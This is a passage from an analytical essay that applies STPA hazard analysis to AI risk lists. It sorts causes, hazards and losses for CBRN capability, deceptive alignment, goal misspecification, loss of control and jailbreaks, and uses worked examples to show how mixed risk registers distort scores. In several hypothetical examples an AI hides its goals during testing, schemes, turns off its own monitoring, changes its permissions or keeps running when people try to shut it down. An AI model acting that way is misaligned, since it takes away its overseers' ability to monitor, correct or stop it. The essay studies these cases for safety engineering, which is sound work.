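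This path uses the word "hazard" at two points, and only the later use fits STPA's definition. The earlier one refers to an opening for an attacker, which is a cause, as are other examples of that sort, such as circumvention of safety guidelines. PRA for AI uses the term even more loosely, defining AI hazards as individual "potential harms or vulnerabilities", which covers both losses and causes. Still, the path keeps the steps in order, and an assessor who fills it in will have written down most of what a typed list needs.

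It also shows how little a capability determines on its own. In their simplified formula, the probability of a harmful scenario is a product:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". In an invented example, assessors think there is a 90% chance that a model can give real help with a pathogen, a 1% chance that somebody then misuses it within the assessment period, and a 2% chance that the misuse kills at least 40,000 people. The chance of the deaths is the product of these, 0.00018 or about 1 in 5,600, so the capability is 5,000 times as likely as the deaths. Better safeguards that cut the chance of misuse tenfold would also cut the chance of the deaths tenfold, but would leave the chance of the capability unchanged.

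Nobody knows such probabilities precisely, so Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors choose from likelihood bands, most of which span a factor of ten. Their workbook was an early version in initial user testing when they described it. Expert reviewers liked the approach, but that doesn't show that it helps assessors find more hazards.

### Deceptive alignment and goal misspecification

Deceptive alignment meets the requirement that a hazard be a state the system must never be in, because no product needs to be deceptively aligned. But for a company that uses an AI agent, it is a cause of a hazard rather than the hazard itself. The company's hazard might be "agent makes payments that nobody has authorised". A deceptively aligned agent might do this on purpose, but an honest one might also do it after misreading an invoice. If a person has to approve every payment, a deceptively aligned agent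 might never be able to make an unauthorised one.

A developer that supplies only the model has a better case for listing a tendency as a hazard. "Model pursues goals in use that it concealed during testing" is a defensible hazard for that developer because it describes the whole product, could lead to a loss, and must never be true. Like "loss of airframe integrity", it also leaves the cause open. The constraint would be very hard to check, because a model that conceals its goals behaves well in tests, but this difficulty doesn't make the hazard a cause.

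Goal misspecification is easier to classify. It occurs when designers give a system an objective that doesn't capture what they want. For example, a call centre might reward an assistant for ending chats quickly, and the assistant might learn to end them before solving the customer's problem. Like the incomplete requirement for the Mars Polar Lander, this is a design error, and so a cause. Its consequences depend on the system, and might range from an annoyed customer at the call centre to a caller left without help on an emergency line.

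### Hazardous events that are not events

Feakins and colleagues, safety and law researchers at the University of York, put these entries in different categories. They criticise the safety cases that people in AI alignment have proposed for frontier models. They argue that these mostly rely on tests of a finished model to justify its release, whereas established safety cases track risks through design, deployment and later use. That criticism doesn't depend on how anyone uses the word "hazard". But they also write that hazards must be "approached consistently and defined clearly", so it is fair to check their examples against that standard.

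They use ISO/IEC Guide 51's definitions of a hazard and a hazardous event, and name CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment as two hazardous events.

| Entry | Their label | An event that can cause harm? | A potential source of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN capabilities | Hazardous event | No, a lasting ability | Yes |
| Deceptive alignment | Hazardous event, and "a hazard" in an appendix | No, a lasting disposition | Yes |
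| Goal misspecification | Hazard | Arguably, if it means the moment when designers set the goal | Yes |

The first two are hazards by their own definitions, rather than hazardous events. Mains voltage in a kettle is likewise a hazard, and the event is somebody touching a live part. For CBRN capabilities, the event would be a model explaining to someone how to make a nerve agent, or that person releasing one.

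Feakins and colleagues also say it is "well-established" that goal misspecification is a hazard. Their only citation for this is a conference paper on the value alignment problem by Malek Mechergui and Sarath Sreedharan, which is weak evidence of how safety engineers classify things. Guide 51's definition supports the label, but it would also support calling almost any cause a hazard.

They also ask whether goal misspecification becomes a hazardous event only when it causes billions of dollars of damage, roughly the threshold for catastrophe in an earlier safety case framework. Under their own definitions, the amount of damage is a matter of severity, which is part of risk, so a misspecified goal is the same type of thing whether it causes a hundred dollars of damage or a billion. The disagreement is about which harms a developer should count, and in STPA the stakeholders decide that.

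The most charitable reading of Feakins and colleagues is that both labels are shorthand. They say that hazardous events appear to be analogous to what alignment researchers call threat models, which describe how a system could come to cause harm. "CBRN capabilities" would then stand for a scenario in which someone uses a model to build a weapon, and "deceptive alignment" for one in which a model hides its goals and later acts on them. Both scenarios contain events, and this reading also fits their case study, where developers control each hazardous event during development, deployment and afterwards. Monitoring a released model could well interrupt someone who is misusing it, but it makes little sense as a way to control the model's capabilities.

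But the shorthand causes trouble in one of their examples. They trace CBRN capability to a model's pretraining data, and say there is too much of that data for developers to design the capability out completely. They then propose to reduce the risk by training the model on human feedback, and to reduce it further by training the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Both methods mainly affect whether the model shares dangerous knowledge, which it may still have. By the last step, they describe the remaining risk as harmful requests that still produce harmful content. That is much closer to a hazard in STPA's sense than the capability is, and developers can work on it even if the capability remains.

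Feakins and colleagues define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but they report that OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced "the risk of scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers, from over 10% to under 1%. These percentages describe a tendency and don't include severity. A model that schemes in 1% of cases could do more damage than one that schemes in 10% if it has access to more important systems.

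### The EU's "sources" of risk

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a code of practice helps them comply. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists capabilities and propensities as sources of systemic risk, separately from the risks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), developers who sign the code work from types of risk, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and give particular attention to four specified risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists these as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

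The EU AI Act's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* supports this separation by treating capability as one of several factors in systemic risk. It describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities and reach, and lists autonomy and access to tools as other influences. A highly capable model that only its developer can use may therefore pose less systemic risk than a weaker one with a hundred million users.

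"Source of systemic risk" resembles Guide 51's definition of a hazard as a "potential source of harm", so an analyst who follows Guide 51 could call everything under the code's heading a hazard. The code's term is still clearer than "hazard" because it doesn't suggest that developers should eliminate whatever it lists. The code encourages methods that address risks "while maintaining beneficial capabilities". Summaries of the code can easily lose the distinction between risks and their sources. ALLAI's summary of the four risks, for example, includes "cyber offense capabilities", which are a source of risk.

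Capabilities also have a proper use as warning signs, because developers can test for them before anyone misuses a model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes certain capabilities as precursors to risks and says developers' safety frameworks generally assess them for this reason. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) considers capability tests insufficient on their own and proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks, which would distinguish a model that can do something dangerous from one that readily does it.

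The code's safety chapter applies to models, but a capability usually becomes dangerous in a product built around a model. A developer that records only a source, such as knowledge of pathogens, and a risk, such as a CBRN attack, still has to identify the hazardous state that links them.

### When a capability can be a hazard

A capability belongs in the hazard column when the system doesn't need it and it is the last dangerous state that the developer can prevent. The clearest example is a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable computers can then use to run the model. After publication, the developer can't screen answers or close accounts. Wisakanto and colleagues' catalogue of ways that risks spread includes a third party deliberately removing a model's guardrails. The worst-case environment for published weights therefore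 contains somebody who has removed the safeguards and has a laboratory. The developer can still control what the model is able to do, but only until publication.

When people can use a model only through the company's own service, the capability is normally just a cause. But the weights could be stolen, so the company also has to consider the hazard "Weights of a model with this capability are outside the company's control." This is a hazard even if the company's scientists need the capability every day, because their work doesn't require the company to lose control of the weights.

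Feakins and colleagues compare the levels in two developers' safety frameworks, Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, to the integrity levels that engineers set for safety equipment. They describe both as outlining capabilities that developers must safeguard against. A developer with such a framework can allow a capability but forbid having it without adequate protection. That combination is a state to prevent, like two aircraft flying too close together. A hazard list entry for it has to specify what counts as adequate protection, or it will be as vague as "unsafe flight".

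The wording also needs a threshold, because "CBRN capability" could describe any model trained on a chemistry textbook. Wisakanto and colleagues grade capabilities and knowledge on scales from 1 to 9, but a general scale doesn't suit a hazard list, because the dangerous level depends on the task and the person. A better entry for published weights would be "Published model enables a person without specialist training to produce a listed pathogen". It passes all five questions, provided that the model's intended users don't need that help.

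Developers will find it easier to write this entry than to show that they have met the constraint. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that testing can establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, so failing to draw out a capability doesn't prove its absence. If testers try for a month to get the instructions and fail, someone who downloads the weights and spends a year on it might still succeed.

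## Losses listed as hazards: bioweapon attacks and loss of control

Many hazard lists include "bioweapon attack" because it is what people most want to avoid, but that is a reason to list it as a loss. A company that publishes a model's weights can decide beforehand what the model is able to do, but not whether someone who downloads it will release a pathogen. "Loss of control", which often appears on the same lists, is harder to classify because people use the term to mean several different things.

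### Why a bioweapon attack is not a hazard of a language model

Someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen still needs materials, equipment, the skill to keep the pathogen alive and a way to release it. How many people then die depends on how quickly doctors recognise the disease and whether they can treat it. The chatbot's developer controls only the answers and perhaps the user's account, so the deaths are outside the system boundary, like those in a town downwind of a nuclear plant.

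A bioweapon attack counts as a loss even though it is deliberate. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a loss as an unwanted outcome that involves harm, damage or cost, and it avoids the word "accident" so that its analysis can cover deliberate misuse.

Inverting the entry "bioweapon attacks" gives the requirement "No bioweapon attacks occur". A developer can't meet this requirement, because an attacker might learn what he needs from a textbook, a colleague or another company's model. A developer can't test it either, because a year without an attack is expected if the safeguards work, but also if they are useless and nobody capable of an attack tries. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes regulators making the mistake of relaxing the rules after a period without accidents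 that may have been luck.

A requirement that no bioweapon attack occurs would also misclassify individual products. A chatbot that helped everyone who asked how to make a bioweapon would meet the requirement as long as nobody carried out an attack, while a chatbot that had never helped anyone would breach it if a terrorist trained at a university laboratory and then carried one out.

### The state that the entry stands for

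The developer can control whether its service helps someone carry out an attack. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's code of practice that deals with systemic risk, describes the risk in roughly these terms, as "enabling" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. Enabling includes making it significantly easier for malicious actors to design, acquire, release or use such weapons.

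A developer could turn "bioweapon attacks" into the hazard "Service gives unvetted users substantial help with designing, acquiring, making or releasing a listed pathogen". The hazard covers more than instructions for making a pathogen because someone who already has one may only need advice on spreading it. It passes the five questions, but the developer would have to define "substantial", perhaps by comparing what novices achieve using the service with what they achieve using a search engine.

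The code's mention of accidents is also useful, because a list that contained only "bioweapon attack" would omit them. For example, a hobbyist might grow a pathogen out of curiosity and accidentally infect his neighbours. The service would have been in the same dangerous state as if he had been a terrorist.

Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts. The companies based these decisions on tests of the models rather than on a forecast of attacks.

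Barrett and colleagues distinguish losses from hazards with a hypothetical example in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read the group chats of terrorism suspects and flag any planned bombing. The loss is "bomb exploding in a crowded area" and the hazard is "unidentified bombing threat". The bombing is a loss, even though the system is meant to prevent bombings, because the agency doesn't control the bombers. The hazard could be worded more tightly, because it also covers threats planned face to face, which a chat monitor couldn't find. "Monitored chats contain a bombing plan that nobody has flagged" would keep the hazard inside the system boundary.

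### What a list loses without the attack

After a developer has identified the right hazard, the analysis should still list "bioweapon attack" as a loss. "Service gives unvetted users substantial help with picking locks" has the same form as the pathogen entry, and analysts can tell which deserves more attention only from the linked losses. They also need the loss to decide how much help is too much.

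The danger also depends on conditions outside the AI system. The European Commission's list of sources of systemic risk includes the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors and the vulnerability of the society or ecosystem that a model might affect. The same chatbot answer is less dangerous once a vaccine is available, and more dangerous if suppliers stop checking who buys their cultures. A developer that records only the state of its own system has no reason to revisit the entry when these conditions change.

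Recording the loss also prompts people to plan for failure. If the service has already helped someone prepare an attack, the developer may have to suspend that person's account and warn the authorities. A team that considers only the hazard might repair the filter and do nothing else.

A bioweapon attack belongs in the loss column, with wording that connects it to the product, such as "Deaths or illness from a pathogen that the service helped someone to make or release".

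### How the type changes for a government

A government can license laboratories, restrict the sale of dangerous materials and pay for disease surveillance. Leveson and Thomas list regulation, the courts and insurance as ways to control safety, and say that a system may be part of a larger one. If analysts draw the system boundary around a government and the organisations it regulates, much of what was part of the environment for the AI developer becomes controllable.

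| Link in the chain | On the developer's list | On the government's list |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives a stranger substantial help with a pathogen | Hazard | Cause |
| Supplier sells him a culture without checking who he is | Environment | Cause |
| Someone without a licence holds a dangerous pathogen | Environment | Hazard |
| He releases it at a railway station | Environment | Environment, unless the police can stop him |
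| Disease spreads for weeks before anyone identifies it | Environment | Hazard |
| People die | Loss | Loss |

The developer's hazard becomes one cause among several, and the government has two hazards of its own. "Bioweapon attack" is still a poor entry for the government's list because it combines the release with the deaths and leaves out the two states that officials can do most about.

The developer is still responsible for its hazard under the wider boundary. *Engineering a Safer World*, a forum post named after Leveson's textbook, quotes the book's argument that government has to step in when companies can't or won't meet their responsibilities for public safety, but that it is much better if management takes responsibility. The post also quotes her warning that standards can take years to develop or change. A company can alter its chatbot's behaviour much sooner.

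Analysts can go wrong by mixing losses to a company with losses to society. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally, and draws the system boundary around the company. The paper treats loss of life as a loss for society, which it calls a higher-level stakeholder, and warns that combining the levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. In its example, the theft of intellectual property is a loss for the developer and could mean uncontrolled proliferation for society. If the stolen property is a model's weights, a government would treat the theft as a step towards its own losses.

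This advice is good for hazards but less persuasive for losses. The boundary limits which states the designers have to prevent, but they should care about deaths on either side of it. A developer's loss column should therefore include deaths among the public, as a nuclear plant's does.

### Three readings of "loss of control"

Analysts can classify "bioweapon attack" once they know where the boundary is, but for "loss of control" they also have to decide what the phrase means. Barrett and colleagues collect several AI safety researchers' accounts of loss of control, three of which affect how to classify it.

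One view treats loss of control as a harm in itself. Barrett and colleagues attribute this view to a 2025 blog post by Francesca Gomez. As they describe it, losing control over an AI is a psychological harm that people should prevent whatever else follows. A second view, which they say is more common, is that losing control leads to a hazardous state, which may then lead to harm. Being without control is itself the hazardous state if somebody's well-being depends on the system working correctly. A third view treats loss of control as a scenario, meaning a course of events. Barrett and colleagues quote an earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report, which defines it as a scenario in which AI systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control", with no clear way to regain it.

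The EU code's wording fits the hazardous state best. It describes risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which separates the inability from the harm that may result. The code also mentions possible causes, such as deception and resistance to goal modification.

The latest edition of the International AI Safety Report still uses the word "scenario" for loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes the report's definition, in which the systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and people could regain it only at extreme cost, if at all. The definition does not have "come to" before "operate", so it describes a lasting state more than the course of events that "scenario" suggests.

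Other definitions of loss of control differ more widely. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus in the AI literature, and found that definitions from other industries didn't help. In aviation, the phrase can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry that somebody has lost a radioactive source. For AI, the Gladstone Action Plan defines loss of control as a "failure mode". A bill in the US Senate includes any scenario in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, covers an assistant that answers in English when asked for French.

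Stix and colleagues deal with this spread by sorting cases by severity and by how hard the harm is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control is very damaging but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example. The scale is sensible for policymakers who need to rank threats, but it puts a minor malfunction and human extinction under one name. A company that copied "loss of control" into its hazard list would have to say which degree it meant.

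### What each reading requires of a list

| Reading | Where it belongs | What analysts need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in itself | Loss column | Who values control, and which system states could take it from them |
| Hazardous state | Hazard column | Which system, what its operators must be able to do, how quickly, and the losses that could follow |
| Scenario | No single column | The separate causes, states and losses that make up the scenario |

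In STPA, stakeholders may count anything they value as a loss, so loss of control can be one. Carlucci and colleagues list the loss of human control over a company's code or infrastructure as a loss. Psychological harm is a weak reason for doing so. If an agent gave itself control of a company's backups and nobody noticed, control would be lost but nobody would be distressed. A better reason is that people value being in charge, whether or not they know that they no longer are.

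If loss of control is a loss, the list still needs hazards that lead to it, such as "Agent can change the permissions that limit it" or "Agent runs on a server that nobody at the company can switch off". Without them, the designers have only the instruction that people must not lose control.

The argument for treating loss of control as a state rather than a loss is that its consequences vary so much. The House of Lords Library notes that the impact would depend on the AI system's powers and objectives, and could be far worse if the system controlled weapons or financial systems. An appointment assistant that keeps running when someone tries to shut it down is a nuisance, but an agent that can move a bank's money might ruin thousands of people if it did the same. A hazard list therefore has to name the system involved.

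A loss-of-control hazard also has to specify which control is lost. In STAMP, the accident model on which STPA rests, a system that operates outside its safety constraints is by definition out of control, as Barrett and colleagues explain. A release of radioactive material is therefore a loss of control, and so are two aircraft flying too close together. This makes "loss of control" on its own almost as circular as "unsafe flight". An aircraft that its pilots can't steer is a proper hazard because it is clear what has stopped responding and to whom.

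Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control, for their AI company, as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. The time limit is the best part of this definition. One of their concerns is a 30-minute delay in monitoring, which they compare with the speed at which an agent can act. If an agent could delete a company's code in two minutes, staff who learned of it half an hour later could still switch the agent off, but too late to prevent the deletion.

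Some developers already assess loss of control as a state. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the risk as "Limited" because the developer found no material erosion of the ability to audit what the model has done, measure its behaviour before release, and intervene in what it does. All three abilities can become safety constraints. However, "no material erosion" is a relative finding, so a developer that had little control over its previous model could report the same result for the next one. The report also compares Beam with other open-weight models, which suggests that other people can run copies. If so, the developer can't intervene in those copies, however well it controls its own.

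Operators can also lose control of a model that obeys every command. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who know they should switch a system off but won't, because their organisation relies on it or powerful people have invested in it. They also report a distinction between active loss of control, in which the AI undermines human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising. Bengio and colleagues place loss of control under "malfunctions", but the passive kind can happen without one. A hospital's hazard should therefore cover both kinds, for example "Hospital cannot stop the triage agent within five minutes and keep admitting patients". An off switch that would close the emergency department does not prevent this hazard, because nobody will use it.

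The scenario reading requires the most work. The European Commission defines a scenario as one in which a systemic risk might materialise. An analyst who lists "loss of control" in this sense still has to describe the events. For example, the cause might be a faulty update that leads a coding agent to turn off its own monitoring. The hazard would be that the agent then changes the company's systems for a week without anyone being able to see what it does, and the loss would be that customers permanently lose their records.

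The latest definition in the International AI Safety Report also describes a state that comes too late for a developer's hazard list. Stix and colleagues point out that the EU code doesn't necessarily imply that loss of control is irreversible, whereas the 2025 edition of the report suggests there is no clear way to regain control. Under the 2026 definition, an incident in which staff bring an agent back under control after an hour with little effort would not count as loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* prefers this definition because it limits planning to catastrophic cases, which is reasonable for emergency planners. But a hazard list is meant to help developers prevent dangerous states, or get out of them while they still can. Listing only a state that people can hardly ever reverse is like listing collisions as an aviation hazard and leaving out "Aircraft violate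 minimum separation standards".

Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" that comes before loss of control. In this state, AI systems have, or could get, enough access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control once misalignment or another malfunction sets it off. This is a good candidate for a hazard on a list for society as a whole, but they don't expect society to avoid the state and instead recommend ways to live in it without disaster. It therefore doesn't meet the "never" requirement, although an individual company could still refuse to let any one agent accumulate that much access.

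For a company's list, the state reading is the best of the three because designers can see from it what they have to prevent. A list for a government or a power grid could use both the state and harm readings if it worded them differently, since writing "loss of control" in both columns would give a hazard that leads to itself. For a power grid, the hazard might be "Operators cannot stop the agent before it cuts off supply" and the loss "People permanently lose the power to decide how the grid is run".

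### Reputational damage and regulatory breach

Companies also put their own losses in hazard columns. Leveson and Thomas include loss of reputation among their examples of losses. Reputation depends on what customers and journalists think, which the company doesn't control. Inverting "reputational damage" gives the requirement "the company's reputation must not suffer", and the easiest way to meet it may be to keep incidents quiet. Under the EU code, companies should report serious incidents, and a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a company could still damage its reputation by reporting as it should. A better entry for the hazard column is "Assistant shows one customer's orders to another", with reputational damage and the customer's lost privacy as linked losses.

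"Regulatory breach" is harder to classify. A fine or a ban is a loss, because a regulator decides whether to impose it. The breach is something the company does, so it could be a hazard on a list that covers the whole company, as in "Company keeps job applicants' data after the legal deadline". Without that detail, the entry is as vague as "unsafe", because it doesn't specify which rule the company might break or how. A company can also obey every rule and still sell something dangerous, especially if AI develops faster than the rules, as Barrett and colleagues warn.

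Leveson and Thomas say that management, customers or government regulations may define the losses for an analysis. If only management defines them, the list may consist mostly of fines and bad publicity, and include injuries from the product only when they cost the company money.

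## What mixed types do to a risk register and a safety case

One mislabelled row in a risk register does little damage, but mixing causes, hazards and losses in one column does more, because people then score, rank and close the rows as if they were all the same kind of thing. People who write a safety case may build their argument on the same rows.

### How common mixing is

The AI Risk Repository, a database run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, is a good place to look for mixed types because it collects other people's lists. It now contains 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks, according to *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). The first version drew on 43 documents.

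*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the database, describes two kinds of classification that the researchers found when they tried to sort the risks. Some classifications deal with how, when or why a risk arises, with categories such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake". Others name specific hazards or harms, with categories such as "Misuse" and "Noisy Training Data". No single scheme could cover both, so the researchers built two. The Causal Taxonomy records whether a person or an AI system caused the risk, whether it was caused on purpose, and whether it arose before or after release. The Domain Taxonomy sorts the same risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

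This is good evidence that the field as a whole mixes types, but weaker evidence that individual lists do, because a collection of pure lists, some of causes and some of harms, would have caused the same difficulty. However, Slattery and colleagues found "Noisy Training Data", which is a cause under STPA, among the hazards and harms.

Sorting risks in these two ways doesn't separate causes, failure modes and losses either. People carry out both jailbreaks and bioweapon attacks on purpose after a model's release, so they would presumably get the same code in the Causal Taxonomy. That code is the most common, covering 18% of the risks in the database.

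In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues object that MIT's two taxonomies are "not cleanly separated by cause and effect". Their example is the domain "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", which they say could also count as a set of causal factors. The 2026 version still has this domain. The Domain Taxonomy's socioeconomic domain also mixes the two, listing the causes "governance failure" and "competitive dynamics" alongside "environmental harm", which is a loss.

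Gipiškis and colleagues propose a taxonomy of harms and separate dimensions for classifying risk sources, such as intent and stage of emergence. They define a harm as a negative event or social development that involves damage or loss, and a risk source as something that can give rise to risk. This is a cleaner division, but they treat "hazard" as essentially another word for "risk source", which leaves no place for a dangerous state between the causes and the harm, so some of these states are listed as harms. One of their examples of a harm is dangerous content, such as content about CBRN weapons. A chatbot that gives such content to a stranger is in a hazardous state, but nobody has suffered damage yet. Another example is "automated decision-making", which might do no damage.

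*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), written for an AI auditing company, says that most taxonomies confuse harms, the ways harms surface, and root causes. In its example, a catalogue lists "dataset bias" next to "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity". An auditor using this list has to work out which entry to measure, which to look for in the system and which to recommend changing. The example is convincing, but the company is presenting its own taxonomy as the remedy and doesn't say how many lists it checked. Its taxonomy also includes "Organisational Readiness", a category covering skills and leadership that looks much like the lack of team diversity it classes as a root cause.

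Mistakes in the other direction also occur. AIAAIC, which keeps a public record of AI incidents, examined several taxonomies of risks and harms. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, report that a Microsoft taxonomy classifies "inadequate fail-safes", a design flaw, as a harm. They also criticise a paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell for listing "security breaches" as a harm beside monetary loss and reputational damage. The second case is less clear, since a breach that exposes private data is very close to a loss.

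Their most relevant example is the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which described *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) as a taxonomy of hazards. Pownall co-wrote the taxonomy, so he isn't a neutral critic, but the word "harms" is in its title. Abercrombie and colleagues may have added to the confusion by also calling it a taxonomy of "near-term risks and harms" in the paper.

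Pownall and Kanayama distinguish types by time, using "harm" for what has already happened and "risk" for what lies in the future. They want this distinction because they think companies discuss speculative risks to avoid responsibility for present damage, and it serves their purpose. It would not help with a risk register, where nearly every row is about the future, so a jailbreak and the deaths it might lead to would both be risks.

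Earlier work on AI safety was similarly loose with these terms. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, writes that AI literature often uses "hazards", "risks" and "threats" interchangeably, although they mean different things in the fields they come from. Khlaaf defines a hazard as a condition that can result in a system producing harm, and assessing risk means judging the hazard's likelihood and severity. A threat, a term from security, is an undesirable event that affects a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Khlaaf notes that a threat can sometimes count as a hazard, so the terms overlap somewhat even in careful use.

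These critics all chose their examples, and none counted how many lists mix types. Mixing is clearly common enough that people with quite different purposes keep running into it, but we can't tell from this evidence whether it affects half of all AI lists or nine in ten.

### One danger, three scores

People often score a row in a risk register by multiplying probability by severity. The MIT database doesn't supply either number, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't capture interactions between risks. A company that copies rows from the database therefore has to score them itself, without knowing from the database which rows are steps on the same causal path.

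Suppose a company's register has separate rows for "jailbreak", "chatbot gives weapon instructions" and "weapon attack". The numbers here are invented. In a given year there is a 0.5 chance of a serious jailbreak. If one happens, there is a 0.1 chance that the chatbot gives somebody usable weapon instructions, and if it does, there is a 0.01 chance that an attack follows. An attack has a severity of 100, and the assessors give all three rows that severity because each could end in an attack.

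| Row | Probability in a year | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Chatbot gives weapon instructions | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 100 | 5 |
| Weapon attack | 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 | 100 | 0.05 |

The expected loss is the probability of the attack multiplied by its severity:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.05

Only the last row's score equals the expected loss. The jailbreak row's score is 1,000 times as high, although a jailbreak matters here only because it might lead to the attack. The scores add up to 55.05, about 1,100 times the expected loss.

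Careful assessors would probably notice that most jailbreaks don't lead to attacks, and would lower the severity of that row. If they did this perfectly, each row would score 0.05, which is a correct estimate of the danger on that path, but the total would be 0.15, three times too high. Better estimates can't solve this, because the rows describe the same danger at different stages and someone has to record that they are connected.

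A company could make this mistake by scoring MIT's subdomains one by one. The jailbreak would fall under "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", the model's knowledge of weapons under "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", and the attack under "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". Slattery and colleagues sensibly recommend the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews, but they warn that many risks span more than one domain, so it would not be sensible to score each subdomain as a separate danger.

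### The path that stays open

The register so far has only one path to the dangerous state. Suppose there is also a 0.02 chance in a year that the chatbot gives the instructions in response to a plain request. This path adds 0.02 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.02 to the expected loss, bringing the total to 0.07.

| Cause | Chance of causing the hazard in a year | Expected loss | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 0.05 | 0.05 | 71% |
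| Plain request that the model never learned to refuse | 0.02 | 0.02 | 29% |
| Total | 0.07 | 0.07 | 100% |

The probabilities and the expected losses match only because a 0.01 chance of an attack times a severity of 100 equals 1.

If the security team builds a perfect filter for jailbreaks and closes that row, the total on the mixed register falls from 55.05 to 5.05, a drop of 91%. The real expected loss falls from 0.07 to 0.02, a drop of 71%. The other two rows got their probabilities from the jailbreak row, so a manager could reasonably conclude that those probabilities are now near zero and close both rows as well. The register would then omit the remaining expected loss of 0.02.

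A register that lists the hazard with its causes beside it also makes countermeasures easier to compare. Suppose that instead of the perfect filter the company installs a program that screens every answer and catches 80% of weapon instructions, however the user obtained them. The expected loss falls to 0.07 × 0.2 = 0.014, below the 0.02 left by the perfect filter. The program would match the filter if it caught only about 71% of the instructions.

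This comparison assumes that the screen works equally well on both paths, which might not be true. A user who disguises a request can also ask for the answer in code or in an obscure language. If the screen catches 90% of the answers to plain requests but only 60% of the answers to disguised ones, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.022, slightly worse than with the perfect filter. A control on the hazardous state is not always better than a control on a cause, but the company can only compare the two if it knows that both are aimed at the same state.

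### What typing does not fix in the scores

A register with properly typed rows can still have bad scores. In Khlaaf's example, the hazard is a language model producing biased text that disproportionately harms or benefits different groups. Its severity is "critical" and its likelihood is "occasional", meaning a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. This pairs the likelihood of the biased text with the severity of the injuries that might follow.

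In the weapons example, this method would give the hazard a score of 0.07 × 100 = 7, a hundred times the expected loss. This distorts the ranking because the method usually inflates other hazards by different amounts. Suppose the same company sells a dosing assistant with a 0.01 chance per year of showing a dangerous dose, which half the time leads to an overdose with a severity of 10. The dosing hazard scores 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which makes it look 70 times less important than the weapons hazard. But its expected loss is 0.01 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.05, compared with 0.07 for the weapons hazard.

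The register therefore also needs the probability that the hazard leads to the loss. STPA's definition of a hazard deliberately leaves this out because it assumes the worst-case environment. That assumption works well for deciding what the system must never do. A company that wants to rank its hazards has to add the probability back, and it will often be guessing because the probability depends on people and events outside its control.

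Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade the severity of personal data leaks by how often the model leaks the data. A leak in 51% of trials gets a severity of 4 out of 5, and a leak in 84% gets a 5. In a risk register, that frequency would normally be a likelihood. The grades make sense within the company's own method, which also allows a single leak to be treated as serious in regulated settings, but multiplying them by a probability would count frequency twice.

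### Arguing from causes and arguing from hazards

If a developer builds a safety case from a list of causes, the argument needs two premises:

1. Each cause on the list is under control.
2. Nothing outside the list could bring about the hazard.

Developers can gather evidence for the first premise by testing filters, checking labels and auditing suppliers. The second premise is much harder to support, and a case can easily leave it unstated. In the weapons example, a case about jailbreaks alone could fully satisfy the first premise and still leave 29% of the expected loss in place.

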